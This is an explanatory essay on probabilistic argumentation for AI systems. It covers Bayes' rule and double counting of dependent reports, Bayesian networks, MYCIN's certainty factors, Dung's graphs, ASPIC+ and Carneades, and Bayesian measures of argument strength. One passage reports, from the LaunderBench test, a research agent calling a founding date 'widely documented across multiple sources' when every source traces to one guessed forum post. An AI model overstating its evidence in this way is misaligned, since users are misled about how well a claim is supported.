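# Probabilistic argumentation for AI systems that weigh uncertain evidence

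## Why combining evidence needs a standard

Probabilistic argumentation is a family of methods for reasoning from uncertain and often conflicting evidence. A system using these methods sets out the arguments for and against a claim, expresses uncertainty in numbers, and computes how strongly the evidence supports the claim. The work comes from artificial intelligence, philosophy, psychology and law, and typical applications are medical diagnosis, criminal evidence and intelligence analysis. Every such system needs a rule for weighing arguments and combining them. Researchers disagree about which rule to use, and some doubt that the numbers should be probabilities.

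### Two reports for one claim

Suppose a travel assistant program has to tell its user how likely it is that the island ferry is not running today. The ferry doesn't run on one day in five, so the program starts from a probability of 0.2. Then a ticket clerk and a hotel receptionist each send a message saying there is no ferry. Each of them sends such a message on 90% of the days without a ferry and, by mistake, on 10% of the days with one.

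Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that turns a starting probability (the prior) into a new one (the posterior) when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In this form the rule is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

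The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For each message here it is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so each message multiplies the odds by 9. The first raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 0.69. The second raises them to 20.25, a probability of 0.95.

The second multiplication assumes conditional independence. Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one does not change the probability of the other. The clerk's and receptionist's messages meet this condition if each person looks at the harbour and makes mistakes independently of the other. They are far from meeting it if the receptionist only forwards whatever the clerk sends. The second message then arrives whenever the first does, whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio, given the first,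 is 1 and the correct answer stays at 0.69.

Counting days gives the same figures. Out of 1,000 days, 200 have no ferry, and two independent messages arrive on 162 of them. Both messages also arrive on 8 of the 800 days with a ferry, because both people are wrong. So 162 of the 170 days with two messages have no ferry, or 95%. If the receptionist forwards everything, both messages arrive on 180 of the 200 days without a ferry and 80 of the 800 with one, and 180 out of 260 is 69%. A program that outputs 0.95 in the forwarding case has double counted the clerk's observation.

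Most real cases lie between an independent observation and a copy. If the receptionist talked to the clerk but also glanced at the water, the second message might be worth half an independent one. Its likelihood ratio would then be 3, the square root of 9, and the answer would be 0.87. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact values for reports that are each right 65% of the time and share a source. When the correlation between two reports being right is 0.3, a second agreeing report is worth 0.527 of an independent one and a third only 0.176. At a correlation of 0.6, the values drop to 0.243 and 0.031. Counting every source only once therefore also gives wrong answers, because it discards the new information in later reports.

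### Copies that look like confirmation

Three analysts may all predict that a firm will default, one from its audited accounts, one from bank payment data and one from interviews with suppliers. Three others may make the same prediction in different words after reading the same credit report. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) uses this pair of cases to introduce a proof that no method that uses only the analysts' reports can tell such cases apart in general, because identical reports can warrant different posteriors depending on where they came from.

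Bara also measured the effect of wrongly assuming that reports are independent, using more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent that wrote and read reports on invented documents. As the number of reports drawn from a single document rose from 1 to 32, a combination rule that assumed independence became badly overconfident, and the share of cases in which its stated range contained the true value fell from 94.0% to 26.3%. The overconfidence disappeared when Bara held the number of reports fixed and raised the number of separate documents behind them to 16. Filtering out similar reports worked poorly because the filter reacted strongly to changes in wording and hardly at all to a fourfold change in the number of true sources.

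*LaunderBench* (2026), a test of research agents, opens with an example in which an agent reports that a town called Veramoor was founded in 1204 and that this is "widely documented across multiple sources". Every page the agent found does give 1204, but every chain of citations ends at one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Medicine has long had a rule against counting the same evidence more than once. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for reviewers of clinical evidence, treats the study as the unit and asks reviewers to link multiple reports of one study while keeping what is useful in each.

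Some current language models weigh dependent reports accurately when the prompt states how the reports are correlated. Shao and colleagues gave models both the reliability of the reports and their correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source should carry the weight of 1.702 independent reports; Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol 1.702. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three perfect copies a weight of 2.914, when the right weight is 1. An instruction to count each source once brought Haiku closer to the exact answer on copies, but it moved Opus and Sol further from the exact answer when the reports shared a source label and had independent errors. News stories and web searches almost never come with the numbers these prompts supplied, so the good scores reflect the arithmetic and don't test the harder job of finding out who copied whom.

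Source labels can also mislead. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that a correct note about sources helped Gemini 2.5 Pro judge repeated news, but a false note that everything came from one source made it reject true stories too. Independence doesn't guarantee truth either, since ten independent reporters can make the same error.

### Arguments and three ways to attack them

The ferry calculation treats each message as a number, but people who disagree about a ferry are more likely to exchange arguments. *Argument and Explanation* (Hahn and Tešić, 2023) distinguishes between "argument" as a reason, as the unit made up of reasons and the claim they support, and as the activity of debating. Here an argument is one or more premises offered as a reason for a conclusion. In the argument from the clerk's message, the premise is that the clerk wrote "no ferry", and the conclusion is that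 the ferry is not running. The step from premise to conclusion relies on the rule that what the clerk writes about the ferry is usually right. This rule is defeasible, meaning that it holds usually but not always.

Another argument can attack this one in three ways, which *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) defines formally. An undermining attack targets a premise, as when somebody else was using the clerk's account. A rebutting attack targets the conclusion, as when a passenger sends a photograph of the ferry leaving. An undercutting attack targets the step from premise to conclusion. If the clerk was reading last winter's timetable, the message is genuine and the ferry may still be in port, but the message is no longer a reason to think so. Only fallible parts can be attacked, so a strict logical deduction from certain premises is immune. *Argumentation Semantics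 for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) makes explicit that an attack on one part of a longer argument also counts against the whole. An argument graph shows the attacks as arrows between arguments.

This scheme handles the forwarded message poorly. "The receptionist only passed on what the clerk wrote" is closest to an undercutting attack, because it is an objection to what the message adds, not to the premise or the conclusion. But an attack that simply defeats the receptionist's argument goes too far, because the forwarded message would have carried the full likelihood ratio of 9 if the clerk's own message had never reached the program. The forwarded message's value depends on what else the program already has, and a plain list of attacks cannot record that.

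### Bayesian networks and explaining away

Bayesian networks can represent how pieces of evidence depend on each other. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are uncertain variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the second may depend directly on the first. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every state of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Leaving out an arrow asserts a conditional independence. In the ferry case, two independent witnesses are represented by two arrows from "ferry running", one to each message. If a receptionist forwards the clerk's message, the arrows instead form a chain from the ferry to the first message and from the first message to the second. These two graphs lead to the numbers 0.95 and 0.69, respectively.

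A three-node example comes from Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, where it is part of a larger network about a Mr. Holmes and his burglar alarm. Burglary and earthquake each have an arrow to alarm. The tables need six numbers:

| Variable | State of its parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | (none) | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | (none) | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | neither | 0.01 |
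| Alarm | burglary only | 0.95 |
| Alarm | earthquake only | 0.2 |
| Alarm | both | 0.96 |

The probability of any full state of affairs is a product of entries from the tables, such as p(burglary) × p(earthquake) × p(alarm given both of these). Every other probability follows from sums of these products. Before the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary is 1 in 10,000. If the alarm sounds, it rises to about 1 in 107. If Holmes then learns that there has been an earthquake, it falls to about 1 in 2,100. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent before the alarm sounds, but the earthquake accounts for the alarm, which is then much weaker evidence of a burglary. This pattern, in which learning of one cause lowers the probability of another, is called explaining away.

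How far the probability falls depends on the tables. In an example from *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020), either rain or a sprinkler is enough on its own to make a lawn wet. Learning that it rained then returns the probability of the sprinkler to its starting value. In Holmes's case, even during an earthquake, a burglary makes the alarm 4.8 times as probable (0.96 against 0.2), so the alarm is still some evidence of a burglary. Korb and colleagues list explaining away and dependent evidence among the patterns that people find surprisingly hard.

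In larger networks, the method can require far fewer numbers than a full probability distribution. Heckerman's full example, which adds a radio newscast and two telephone calls, has six true-or-false variables, and its tables hold 12 numbers. Without independence assumptions, a probability distribution over six such variables requires 63.

### What persuades and what should persuade

Bayes' rule and the definitions of attack are both normative proposals for how a reasoner ought to treat evidence. This differs from describing what changes people's minds, since a reasoner can match that description perfectly and still be wrong every time. *The Bayesian Approach to Robust Argumentation Machines*, a research proposal, discusses both which arguments convince others and which should convince us.

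Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, gives a simple reason for wanting a normative standard. People can make up arguments for any position. If all of those arguments were equally good, exchanging them could not lead anyone towards the truth, because the arguments for a true claim would be no better than the arguments for its opposite. Anyone who argues to find something out therefore assumes that some arguments are better than others. A program meant to give good advice also depends on this assumption, since it has to filter, weigh and integrate what it reads.

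Hahn thinks intuition cannot supply the standard. Psychologists who study persuasion often classify arguments as strong or weak by asking a group of people beforehand, but this only establishes which arguments the group thought were strong, not whether the group was right. The fact that most people find an argument convincing doesn't show that they should, just as litter in the street doesn't show that people should litter. A standard needs its own justification, and Hahn proposes Bayesian probability because of arguments about the consistency and accuracy of beliefs.

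Without a standard, some measurements would not count as findings of error. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, compared how strongly models favoured various answers to arithmetic problems before and after an outside source proposed one. In the nine models in this test, the earlier odds carried over with a weight between 0.20 and 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. Those weights are errors only by comparison with the odds form of Bayes' rule, which requires the earlier odds to carry over in full, with a weight of 1.

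### The certainty factors of MYCIN

Builders of medical software ran into the problem in the 1970s. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections, stored its knowledge as several hundred rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". The doctors who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". MYCIN's makers tried probabilities first, but the data for estimating them were scarce. Medical programs usually made the simplifying assumption that findings were conditionally independent given each disease, which was often false. So Shortliffe and Buchanan instead gave each rule a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence should change belief in the hypothesis. Two positive factors x and y for the same hypothesis combine into x + y − xy, so 0.5 and 0.9 make 0.95.

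Patrick Suppes, a philosopher on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the team to say whether they were modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a later chapter by MYCIN's makers, says the team was doing neither and wanted a program that performed well and made sense to doctors.

The same chapter describes how MYCIN handled conflicting evidence. The first version of the program combined the supporting evidence into one factor and the opposing evidence into another, then subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring the support to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 then cut the total to 0.199, just under the threshold of 0.2 below which MYCIN ignored a conclusion. The makers thought this was wrong, and it sometimes led to wrong inferences. From about 1977 they divided the difference by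 1 minus the smaller of the two factors, which brought the total for the same evidence to more than 0.99. Both formulas look sensible on paper, yet the same evidence came out as near-ignorance under one and near-certainty under the other. The makers could choose between them using the program's record and their own sense of a reasonable result, but they had no account of what the number was supposed to measure.

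In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), Adams showed that a substantial part of the certainty factor scheme follows from probability theory if the pieces of evidence are assumed to be statistically independent. Adams also showed that certainty factors can rank a less probable hypothesis above a more probable one. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8, the first is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75. This happens because a certainty factor measures the change in belief rather than the resulting belief.

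The original definition of MYCIN's certainty factors in terms of probabilities made the result depend on the order of the evidence. Starting from a probability of 0.4, a certainty factor of 0.7 followed by one of −0.5 leads to 0.41, while the reverse order leads to 0.76. In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1985) therefore started from the properties that MYCIN's developers had wanted, including order-independence, and found that every probabilistic quantity with those properties is a function of the likelihood ratio.

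One of Heckerman's translations turns a likelihood ratio λ above 1 into a certainty factor of (λ − 1)/λ, so a message about the ferry with a ratio of 9 has a factor of 8/9. MYCIN's formula combines two of these factors into 80/81, which corresponds to a ratio of 81. Bayes' rule gives the same ratio for two independent witnesses, since 9 × 9 = 81. But MYCIN's formula also gives 80/81 when the receptionist has only forwarded the clerk's message, because it has no input for that fact. Heckerman gives the example of the Chernobyl disaster, when radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands dead all went back to one telephone interview. The formula combines their certainty factors as though there had been three separate investigations.

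The independence MYCIN required was stricter than the assumption its makers had set out to avoid. Pieces of evidence had to be independent of each other both when a given hypothesis was true and when it was false, which is close to impossible with three or more competing diagnoses. The rules also could not represent explaining away. With a rule "if alarm, then burglary", an earthquake that makes the alarm more credible also makes the burglary more credible, when it should do the opposite. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglary does not fix this, because it would lower the probability of a burglary even when nobody had heard an alarm.

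MYCIN nonetheless made good decisions, which its makers considered comparable to those of experts. Adams thought this was because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. The makers added that it only had to identify a cluster of leading hypotheses, and conceded that there would be reason to doubt the method if it had to pick the single best one. A faulty rule can work well enough on a task that tolerates its errors, so good performance on one task is weak evidence for using the rule on another.

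Bayesian networks, developed in the 1980s, replaced certainty factors in much of this work. Shortliffe came to agree with the critics. He and Heckerman concluded in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that these networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

Research on argumentation developed separately, partly out of logic programming, and studied reasoning in which a new fact can force the withdrawal of an old conclusion. According to Hahn and Tešić, much of this work was meant, openly or tacitly, as an alternative to probability, and some of the alternatives turned out to be "probability in disguise", as certainty factors had. The proposal on argumentation machines, though itself Bayesian, grants that most Bayesian work on argument has dealt with a single step from premise to claim, and that the rival frameworks have been better at handling long disputes in which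 claims, sub-claims and rebuttals affect one another.

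## Judging arguments by questions and counterarguments

Many theorists hold that an argument deserves acceptance if it survives criticism, whether or not anyone can assign it a probability. One looks for objections and accepts the argument if every objection can be answered. Judges, doctors and committees already work much like this, and they rarely have the likelihood ratios that Bayes' rule needs. The idea comes from philosophers who studied everyday argument, and AI researchers later defined it exactly.

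### Toulmin's model

In the 1950s the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into parts, using an example about a man called Harry. The datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the claim is that he is a British subject. The warrant connecting them is the general rule that people born in Bermuda are usually British subjects. If a critic challenges the warrant, the arguer can offer the law on nationality as backing. A qualifier such as "presumably" expresses how firmly the claim follows. What Toulmin called the rebuttal is an exception to the warrant, such as Harry having become an American citizen. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, warn that this name is confusing, because an exception stops the warrant from applying and so supports an undercutting attack rather than a rebutting one.

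Stating the warrant lets critics challenge it directly, but a rule about nationality fails for different reasons than a rule about trusting experts. Douglas Walton and other philosophers therefore collected argument schemes, templates for common kinds of everyday argument. Each scheme has a list of critical questions for testing arguments that use it.

### The appeal to expert opinion

Walton's scheme for an appeal to expert opinion has two premises and a conclusion:

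- Source E is an expert in a subject domain that contains proposition A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- So A may plausibly be taken as true.

An argument from expert opinion comes with six critical questions. Suppose a newspaper cites a toxicologist who says that a food dye is harmless, and a reader asks whether the toxicologist is reliable but gives no reason for doubt. Theories differ on whether the argument should fail until the newspaper answers. According to one, asking the question is enough to shift the burden of proof back to the newspaper. According to another, the reader has to bring some evidence first.

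Gordon and colleagues apply each theory to different questions. Their software model, Carneades, has three kinds of premise. The arguer must support an ordinary premise from the start. An assumption holds until somebody questions it, and an exception counts against the argument only if the critic supports it with evidence. Their version of the expert scheme sorts the questions roughly as follows:

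| Critical question | Kind of premise | Who must produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is E as an expert? | Assumption | The arguer, once somebody asks |
| Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Ordinary premise | The arguer, from the start |
| Does E's testimony imply A? | Ordinary premise | The arguer, from the start |
| Is E reliable? | Exception | The critic |
| Is A consistent with what other experts say? | Exception | The critic |
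| Does evidence support A? | Assumption | The arguer, once somebody asks |

Reliability is classed as an exception because a critic can point to a case of unreliable behaviour more easily than an arguer can prove there has never been one. Gordon and colleagues regard this classification as a policy choice that may differ between domains. A drug regulator, for instance, might want applicants to show from the start that their experts are reliable.

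### Dung's argument graphs

Objections can have objections of their own, and a list of questions doesn't determine what to accept after several rounds of objections. The standard mathematical treatment is Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. In nonmonotonic reasoning, new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.

Dung starts from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his example, two people from countries at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the second's government refuses to recognise his. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the second's government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins.

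To make this precise for any pattern of attacks, Dung ignores the content of the arguments. An abstract argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a list of which arguments attack which, so it is an argument graph whose arrows are all attacks. The main definitions are:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
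- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

For a finite graph, one can compute the grounded extension by starting with the empty set and repeatedly replacing the current set with everything it defends. Write F(S) for the arguments that a set S defends, and take three arguments about a drug:

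- A: The drug is safe, since the trial saw no harm.
- B: The trial cannot be trusted, since many patients dropped out.
- C: The dropout report concerned another trial.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. The computation takes three steps:

1. The empty set has no members to answer an attack, so it defends only arguments without attackers. C is the only one, and F(∅) = {C}.
2. A's only attacker is B, and C attacks B, so {C} defends A. It also defends C, which still has no attacker. It doesn't defend B, because nothing attacks C. So F({C}) = {A, C}.
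3. The same reasoning gives F({A, C}) = {A, C}. The set has stopped changing, so {A, C} is the grounded extension.

The drug argument is acceptable because the only argument attacking it is defeated. Without C, the first step would give {B}, and A would never enter the set.

The three arguments form eight possible sets. Five of them are conflict-free, and three of those are admissible: the empty set, {C} and {A, C}. The set {A} isn't admissible because B attacks A and A doesn't attack B. Since {A, C} contains the other two admissible sets, it is the only preferred extension.

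Grounded and preferred extensions can differ when arguments attack each other. Suppose a fourth argument, D, is that the report did concern this trial because it names the same hospital. C and D attack each other, so every argument now has an attacker. The empty set therefore defends nothing, and the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {A, C} and {B, D}. A sceptical reasoner who relies on the grounded extension would accept none of the four arguments, while a credulous reasoner could adopt either preferred extension.

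Dung admits that nobody can formally prove that his theory is the correct account of acceptable argument, and argues for it from examples. He shows that several earlier systems for reasoning with defaults, and solutions to some problems in game theory, are special cases of it. This is good evidence that his definitions capture something common to those systems, but weaker evidence that people ought to reason by them, since the systems could share a mistake.

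### Building arguments with ASPIC+

Dung's theory leaves open what an argument consists of and when one argument attacks another, and both are needed to build a graph. ASPIC+, a framework that grew out of a European research project, fills this gap by building arguments from premises and two kinds of rules. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, illustrate the rules with a man called John. If John was in Holland Park, and Holland Park is in London, then John was in London. This is a strict rule, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If a witness says that John was in Holland Park, then he presumably was, which is a defeasible rule. Arguments can chain several such steps. Premises are either axioms, which cannot be attacked, or ordinary premises, which can.

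In this framework, an argument scheme is a defeasible rule, and its critical questions point to possible counterarguments. A question about a premise points to an undermining attack, and a question about a source's honesty points to an undercutting attack.

In the drug example, argument A applies the defeasible rule that a drug is safe if a trial of it finds no harm. B's premises are that a report shows many dropouts and that the report is about this trial. Its conclusion is that the rule doesn't apply here, so B undercuts A. C's conclusion, based on a registration number in the report, is that the report is about another trial, so C undermines B's second premise. That premise also attacks C, because it contradicts C's conclusion.

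Which of these attacks succeed depends partly on a ranking of arguments that the user supplies. An undermining or rebutting attack fails if its target ranks strictly above the attacker. An undercutting attack succeeds whatever the ranking. So B defeats A in any case, and the ranking of C against B's second premise decides the rest:

- If C ranks higher, C defeats B and the grounded extension contains A.
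- If the premise ranks higher, C's attack fails. B survives and A does not.
- If neither ranks higher, the two defeat each other. The grounded extension then contains none of A, B and C, as in the stand-off between C and D.

A strength of this approach is that its designers can prove that accepted conclusions will be consistent, provided they choose the rules carefully. Suppose somebody wears a ring, and so is presumably married, but also loves parties, and so is presumably a bachelor. Suppose also that there is a strict rule that married people are not bachelors, and that the rule about rings is weaker than the rule about parties. The argument for "not a bachelor" is then too weak to defeat the argument for "bachelor". The argument for "bachelor" cannot attack it either, because ASPIC+ forbids attacks on the conclusion of a strict rule. Both survive, and the system accepts a contradiction.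 Adding the reversed rule, that bachelors are not married, fixes this. It extends the stronger argument to the conclusion "not married", which defeats the weaker argument for "married". Modgil and Prakken describe a general theorem that accepted conclusions never contradict each other if the strict rules include all such reversals, the axioms are consistent and the ranking meets some reasonable conditions.

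### Proof standards in Carneades

A murder conviction should require stronger support than an idea in a brainstorming session. Carneades therefore gives each statement a proof standard, which the arguments for it (pro) and against it (con) must meet. Only applicable arguments count, meaning those whose premises hold and whose exceptions do not. In *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, Gordon and Walton define four standards, assuming that an audience, such as a judge or jury, has given each argument a weight between 0 and 1.

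- Scintilla of evidence: there is at least one applicable pro argument.
- Preponderance of the evidence: the heaviest pro argument outweighs the heaviest con argument.
- Clear and convincing evidence: in addition, the heaviest pro argument weighs more than a threshold α and leads by more than a threshold β.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: in addition, the heaviest con argument weighs less than a threshold γ.

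*Probabilistic Semantics for the Carneades Argument Model Using Bayesian Networks*, by Grabmair, Gordon and Walton, translates Carneades graphs into Bayesian networks and gives an example from a civil case. A farmer is accused of burning down his brother's farm, and only the motive is in dispute. The brother had once stolen a sheep from him, so revenge is a plausible motive, and this argument has a weight of 0.6. The counterargument, that brothers tend to be loyal to each other, has a weight of 0.4. The motive meets the preponderance standard because 0.6 is more than 0.4. If the clear and convincing standard required a weight above 0.5 (α) and a lead above 0.3 (β), the motive would fail it, because the lead is only 0.2. Gordon and Walton leave the thresholds to the rules of each kind of case.

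Proof standards can also decide who loses a tie. Gordon and colleagues describe a murder trial in which one witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and another that the defendant had time to run away. If neither argument has priority, the claim of self-defence stands in a criminal court, where the prosecution has to disprove it, and the murder charge fails. In a civil court the defendant has to prove self-defence, so the same tie defeats the claim. They compare this example to the case of O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder and later lost a civil case about the same killings. A Bayesian could get the same split by requiring a higher probability of guilt in the criminal court, so the example is a better argument for having different standards than for avoiding probability.

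Ties have a less welcome effect in the drug example. Suppose again that C and D disagree about the statement that the dropout report concerned this trial, and that neither argument has priority. If the statement has to meet the "best argument" standard, some argument for it must have priority over every argument against it. None does, so B loses a premise and no longer applies, and Carneades accepts that the drug is safe. The grounded extension of the same graph leaves the drug's safety open.

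Gordon and colleagues defend this behaviour by arguing that whoever relied on the statement had the burden of proving it and did not. They acknowledge an opposing view, due to Makinson and Schlechta, that an argument caught in an unresolved conflict should keep interfering with others as a "zombie". The opposing view looks better for drug safety, since a serious and unresolved doubt about a trial is a reason not to rely on the trial. A modeller can get that result in Carneades by giving the statement the same standard as self-defence in a criminal court, so that it stands unless an argument against it has priority, but the modeller has to foresee the problem.

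Carneades also has a simple protection against double counting. Because the arguments may not be independent, Gordon and Walton count only the heaviest one on each side instead of adding up the weights. The forwarded message about the ferry therefore adds nothing to the clerk's original. But a second witness who looked at the harbour independently also adds nothing, unless the audience combines the two messages into one argument and gives it a greater weight.

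### Cohen's and Pollock's case against probability

Missing numbers are a practical reason to avoid probability. The philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and John Pollock had an objection that would remain even if every number were known. In a discussion of criminal evidence, *Editors’ Review and Introduction*, by Prakken, Bex and Mackor, summarises their view that proof is about justified belief and that a degree of justified belief is not a probability.

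A probability of 50% can reflect either knowledge or ignorance. If a coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, there is good evidence for a probability of 0.5. If a coin is visibly bent and nobody has ever tossed it, 0.5 may still be the best available number, but only because there is no reason to favour either side. The two cases differ in the weight of evidence, meaning how much evidence there is. A probability based on a large body of evidence is better justified than the same probability based on a small part of it, but the number alone doesn't show the difference.

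Bayesians have a partial answer, which is that new evidence changes the probability of heads more for one coin than for the other. Suppose that before any tosses, every possible bias of each coin is equally probable. If the bent coin then lands heads once, the probability of heads on its next toss rises from 0.5 to 0.667. One more head for the coin with 1,000 tosses raises it only from 0.5 to 0.5005. So a full Bayesian model contains the information about weight. Cohen and Pollock could accept this and still deny that 0.5, or 0.95 in a criminal trial, measures how well justified a belief is. The disagreement is then over whether a verdict should depend on the probability alone or also on the amount of evidence behind it.

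Pollock's theory starts from reasons. An object's looking red is a reason to believe that it is red, even for someone who doesn't know how often red-looking things are red. Learning that a red light is shining on the object undercuts this reason. Bayesians can explain this example too, by saying that the red light brings the likelihood ratio of the red appearance down to about 1. Pollock differs from them more sharply in holding that a chain of reasons is as strong as its weakest link, whereas the probability that every step is right usually falls as a chain gets longer.

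Prakken and colleagues also report objections to using probability in court. Many people find Bayesian reasoning difficult and counterintuitive, so requiring it might cause more errors than it prevents. Courts could also neglect evidence that is hard to quantify, such as testimony, in favor of evidence that is easy to quantify. These are reasons to doubt that courts should calculate probabilities, even if a perfect calculation would give the right answer.

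Prakken (2018), in *Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure*, points out that probabilities belong to statements and events, and that an argument is generally neither. So anyone who assigns a probability to an argument first has to explain what it is the probability of.

### Missing strengths and unexplained questions

The main objection to judging arguments by criticism alone is that it doesn't establish how strong an argument is, or why its tests are the right ones. Hahn and Tešić argue that Toulmin's model has no real normative component, because any statement counts as a reason if somebody offers it as one. For example, "Harry was born on a Tuesday, so he is British" fits the model. The warrant would be that people born on Tuesdays are usually British, and the backing could be that Harry's uncle says so.

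Hahn and Tešić consider critical questions an improvement, but think the normative foundation of these questions remains unexplained. The list for expert opinion looks sensible, but the scheme doesn't explain why it has these six questions or how much a bad answer should matter. The list also has no direct question about how likely the expert would be to assert A if A were false. A toxicologist who calls every dye harmless provides no evidence about any particular dye, however credible and well qualified she is. The reliability question comes close, but the scheme doesn't define reliability. Bayesian models of expert testimony can represent such questions as variables, which gives a reason for asking them.

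Dung's graphs have a similar gap. The drug graph is the same whether 3% or 60% of the patients dropped out, and whether the trial had 50 patients or 50,000. C is acceptable because nothing attacks it, even if it is only a rumour. An argument can also lack attackers because nobody has looked for any, so a lack of attackers means little unless someone has seriously searched for objections.

ASPIC+ and Carneades can account for the strength of arguments, but the user or the audience must supply the strengths. In the arson case, the weights 0.6 and 0.4 are guesses about what a jury will find persuasive. Gordon and Walton describe the weights as ordering arguments by their strength for a particular audience, and they reject a probabilistic reading of proof standards. An order is enough for the preponderance standard, but the clear and convincing standard depends on the difference between two weights,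 and a lead of 0.2 has no clear meaning unless the weights measure something. MYCIN's developers had the same difficulty with certainty factors.

The rankings in ASPIC+ also need a justification, and two examples from Modgil and Prakken show how hard it is to find one. In the first, a professor snores in a university library. Snoring is misbehaviour and misbehaviour is a ground for denying access, but professors should have access. In the second, a person who loves fitness was born in Scotland and is therefore presumably Scottish. Scottish people usually like whisky, but fitness lovers usually don't. The two examples have the same structure and the same ranking of premises and rules. If only the last rule in each argument counts, the conclusions are that the professor should be denied access and that the fitness lover likes whisky. If the weakest parts count, both results are reversed. Modgil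 and Prakken report that some people favour the last rule for legal reasoning, while the weakest parts seem intuitively better for factual questions. That may well be right, but it rests on intuition, which Hahn rejects as a standard.

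## Judging arguments by how far they should change belief

The rankings in ASPIC+ and the weights in Carneades have to come from a user or an audience. Bayesian argumentation instead calculates an argument's strength from how likely its premises would be if the conclusion were true and how likely they would be if it were false. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford and the philosophers Stephan Hartmann and Frank Zenker have done much of this work. They treat the premises as evidence a listener can learn from and the conclusion as a hypothesis, so an argument is as strong as the change of belief its premises warrant. Prakken asked what the probability of an argument would be the probability of. The Bayesian answer is that only statements have probabilities, and an argument's strength is a comparison of those probabilities.

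### Force and final probability

How convinced a listener should be after hearing an argument differs from how much the argument should change their belief. Zenker (2012), in *Bayesian Argumentation*, calls the final probability "strength" and the change "force". There are several ways to measure force. Suppose the ferry clerk's message, with its likelihood ratio of 9, reaches both the travel program, which starts from a probability of 0.2, and a harbour worker who already suspects engine trouble and starts from 0.9.

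| Measure | Travel program | Harbour worker |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Final minus starting probability | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Final divided by starting probability | 3.46 | 1.10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 9 |

The worker's belief can't rise much further, so the difference and the quotient are small. The likelihood ratio is the same for both people. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, point out that people with different starting beliefs can therefore agree on which arguments are better. If they disagree on this, they must also disagree about the evidence itself, such as how often the clerk is wrong.

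The final probability of a conclusion is not enough to judge an argument by, because an irrelevant argument can have a conclusion that was already certain. Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, give the example "The sun will rise tomorrow, because cheese contains milk". The conclusion's final probability is close to 1, but the likelihood ratio is 1, so the argument does not change belief at all. Defeasible rules have trouble with this example because the sun does generally rise when cheese contains milk, so the rule and the premise are both true and the conclusion follows. Anyone building an ASPIC+ system would leave such a rule out because cheese is irrelevant to the sun, but a theory of argument strength ought to supply that kind of judgement.

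Premises are often uncertain themselves. Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, handle this with a rule known as Jeffrey conditionalization. For a reason R and a claim C, it is:

new P(C) = P(C | R) × new P(R) + P(C | not R) × new P(not R)

If the clerk's message arrives garbled and the program is only 80% sure that it says "no ferry", the probability of no ferry is 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.03, or 0.56. The same formula shows what is wrong with "God exists, because God exists", even though the argument is deductively valid. R and C are the same statement, so the formula reduces to new P(C) = new P(R). To become more confident of the conclusion, the listener would first have to become more confident of the premise, and hearing it repeated gives them no reason to do so.

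Godden and Zenker also use probabilities to define two standards from informal logic. A reason is relevant if it raises the probability of the claim, and sufficient if it raises that probability from below a threshold to at least that threshold. The clerk's message would be sufficient for the travel program at a threshold of 0.6 but insufficient at 0.9, though its force is the same.

### The argument from ignorance

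Textbooks have long listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. It infers a claim from a lack of evidence against it, as in "the drug is not toxic, since no toxic effect was found". Yet people accept arguments like this whenever they take a medicine because trials found no side effects. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, work out how convincing the argument should be from three numbers:

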